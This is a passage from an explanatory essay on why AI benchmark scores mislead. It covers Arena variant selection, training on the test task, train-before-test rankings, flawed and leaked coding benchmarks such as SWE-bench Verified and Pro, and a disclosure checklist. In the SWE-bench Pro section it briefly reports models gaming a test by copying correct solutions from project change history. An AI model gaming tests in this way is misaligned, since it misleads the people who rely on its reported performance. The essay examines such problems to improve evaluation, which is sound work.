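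Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replies that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap, but a developer who can choose between scores benefits from that noise. The margins were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. Picking the best of 20 identical copies would then add about 19 points on average. Arena's lower figure implies a standard error of about 5, which requires more votes per model.

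Arena also points out that votes cast after a model's release are unaffected by the selection, so the bias shrinks as they accumulate. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. This addresses luck, but the public still does not learn how the discarded variants did. Willison objects to this because those results would help show how well a company builds models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many variants each developer can test at once, to three for example.

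They also argue that some companies get more training data from Arena than others. Providers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. The experiment does show that training on one kind of prompt can produce a large but narrow gain.

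### Better models and better-prepared models

A lead too large for chance or selection to explain can still come from better preparation for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this problem training on the test task. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal for everyone. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation before the test.

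To separate preparation from the amount of computation used in pretraining, they fitted this equation to the scores of 56 models:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on about 600,000 mathematics examples, the GSM8K advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points.

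The researchers also created the same kind of advantage on purpose by fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice data. Those models then led untouched copies by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups on that data, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. This is good evidence that giving models the same practice data can cancel an advantage gained from earlier training on it.

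The adjustment can overturn comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After it, all three families improved in about the same way as computation increased.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples and then tested it, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how far two benchmarks agree about the order of the models with Kendall's τ:

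τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on half of the pairs of models, as unrelated rankings would on average. Average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of pairs of models in the same order before and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had often disagreed, but their τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

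Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any benchmark will rank the largest above the smallest. The average does not show how consistently benchmarks rank models of similar size, which a customer choosing between close competitors needs to know.

The method measures how well a model does after further training for the task, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. This helps a developer choose a base model to fine-tune. A customer who will use a model as released needs its score without the extra training, because a model that could learn the task but has not will still fail. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. They also note that many benchmarks have no training data and that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

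Equal fine-tuning does not remove shortcuts that the training and test data share. MultiNLI is one of the 24 benchmarks, and its training set has the same artefacts as its test set. Fine-tuning on it lets every model learn to treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. The ranking may then be fair in that every model had the same chance to learn the cue, but a high score still does not show that a model compares premise with hypothesis. Equal fine-tuning also does not reliably remove the advantage a model gets from memorised test items.

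A developer can use the same approach to examine an augmentation gain. In the NLI example, the developer would train both the 70.0% baseline and the 79.0% model on the benchmark's own training set, then test them again. If the 9-point lead disappeared, the augmented data probably taught the model only what ordinary preparation for the benchmark would have. If most of the lead remained, preparation would be a less likely explanation, but leakage or shortcuts from the generator could still account for it.

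### The withdrawal of two coding benchmarks

Comparing models fairly is of little use if the benchmark no longer measures the ability it is named for. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after having three software engineers review each candidate task for flaws.

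In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function named "get_annotation". OpenAI chose the tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. By its count, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are seriously flawed.

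OpenAI also found signs of leakage. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. All three could reproduce exact details of some solutions or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. This shows that some tasks had leaked, but not how many points the leaks added to any model's score.

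Flawed tests can also accept wrong solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stronger tests for about half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions from the top 30 agents that the original tests had accepted. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, it dropped from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank. Machine-written tests can also be too strict, although the researchers took steps to avoid tests that only the reference solution could pass.

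OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. One day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of its tasks. Many tests barely checked the required behaviour, and one accepted only an incorrect solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The company's AI-assisted review judged 27.4% broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken.

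A score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with that many broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests are too lenient, and the two reviews put these at 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark. A model that passed all of these and every sound task, but failed the other broken ones, would score only 75 to 77%. Unless the audits overcounted, models must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests or descriptions. They may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or already known the solutions.

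The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also cheated by copying the correct solution from a project's change history. For this reason, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June. The switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

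### Whether developers report their scores accurately

These problems do not mean that developers generally make up or inflate their numbers. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond with its own tests of eight leading models, one from each developer, released between 2023 and 2025. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's results to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

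Epoch AI's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the comparison would probably miss a small exaggeration by any one developer. Averaging the results is more sensitive. For the seven models whose developers had published their own scores, those scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point. Systematic exaggeration of 5 points therefore looks very unlikely, but 1 or 2 points is possible.

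Epoch AI used the same questions as the developers, so its comparison checks whether the developers reported their results accurately, not whether the questions had leaked. A model that had memorised GPQA-Diamond would do well in both tests. Soofi S's withdrawn score could also have passed this check.

### What a hidden test set can prevent

Keeping the questions secret prevents the most direct leaks and allows a comparison with public questions, as in ARC Prize's test of HRM.

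Even when the test questions are hidden, a model can still raise its score through shortcuts or practice with the answer format if those questions resemble the public ones. Hidden tests can also be as faulty as public ones. Models could not see SWE-bench Verified's tests while they worked, but the code and solutions were public.

Developers can also learn about a hidden test from the scores it returns. A leaderboard can limit this by revealing less. Bertran and colleagues tried the extreme version, telling an agent only whether each new model beat its previous best. The agents did at least as well as those that saw exact scores. This feedback also makes it possible to limit how far luck and selection could have distorted the results. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's score on the hidden items and its true accuracy is no larger than:

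√(ln(2N / δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of hidden items and N is the number of different feedback histories that could have led to the model. For the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, N is about 14 million. With 5,000 items and an overall error probability of 5% shared equally among seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 points. It stays this low because it depends on the logarithm of N rather than on N itself. With 500 items, the limit would be 15 points, which is too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard. The guarantee also fails if the test items have leaked, and it covers only accuracy on questions like the hidden ones.

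### What an entry should disclose

A model trained on augmented data needs a fuller description than its name and score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to publish routine reports on how they removed test items, along with scores that take leaks into account. Gevers and colleagues propose a checklist for anyone who uses a benchmark. For augmented data, the most useful information would be the following:

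| What to disclose | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date, prompts, scaffold and number of attempts per question | Whether the score belongs to the model they can use |
| The result for each item | Whether a lead over another system holds in a paired test |
| The number of variants tested, their scores and the rule for choosing one | How much selection may have raised the score |
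| The original datasets, the generator, its instructions and any filtering | Where test items or new cues could have entered |
| The methods used to search for leaks, the number of items removed and the score without suspected leaks | How much leakage may remain |
| How many new examples use the benchmark's format, and the score after practice on unrelated questions in that format | Whether the model is better or better prepared |
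| Partial-input scores before and after augmentation | Whether the new data made the labels easier to guess |
| Any use of test questions or scores in writing or choosing examples | Whether the test was still independent of the training data |

Publishing the augmented data is better still, because outsiders can then look for problems the developer missed, as they did with Soofi S. If the data contain private or licensed text, the developer can ask an independent group to search the data for test items and publish the findings.
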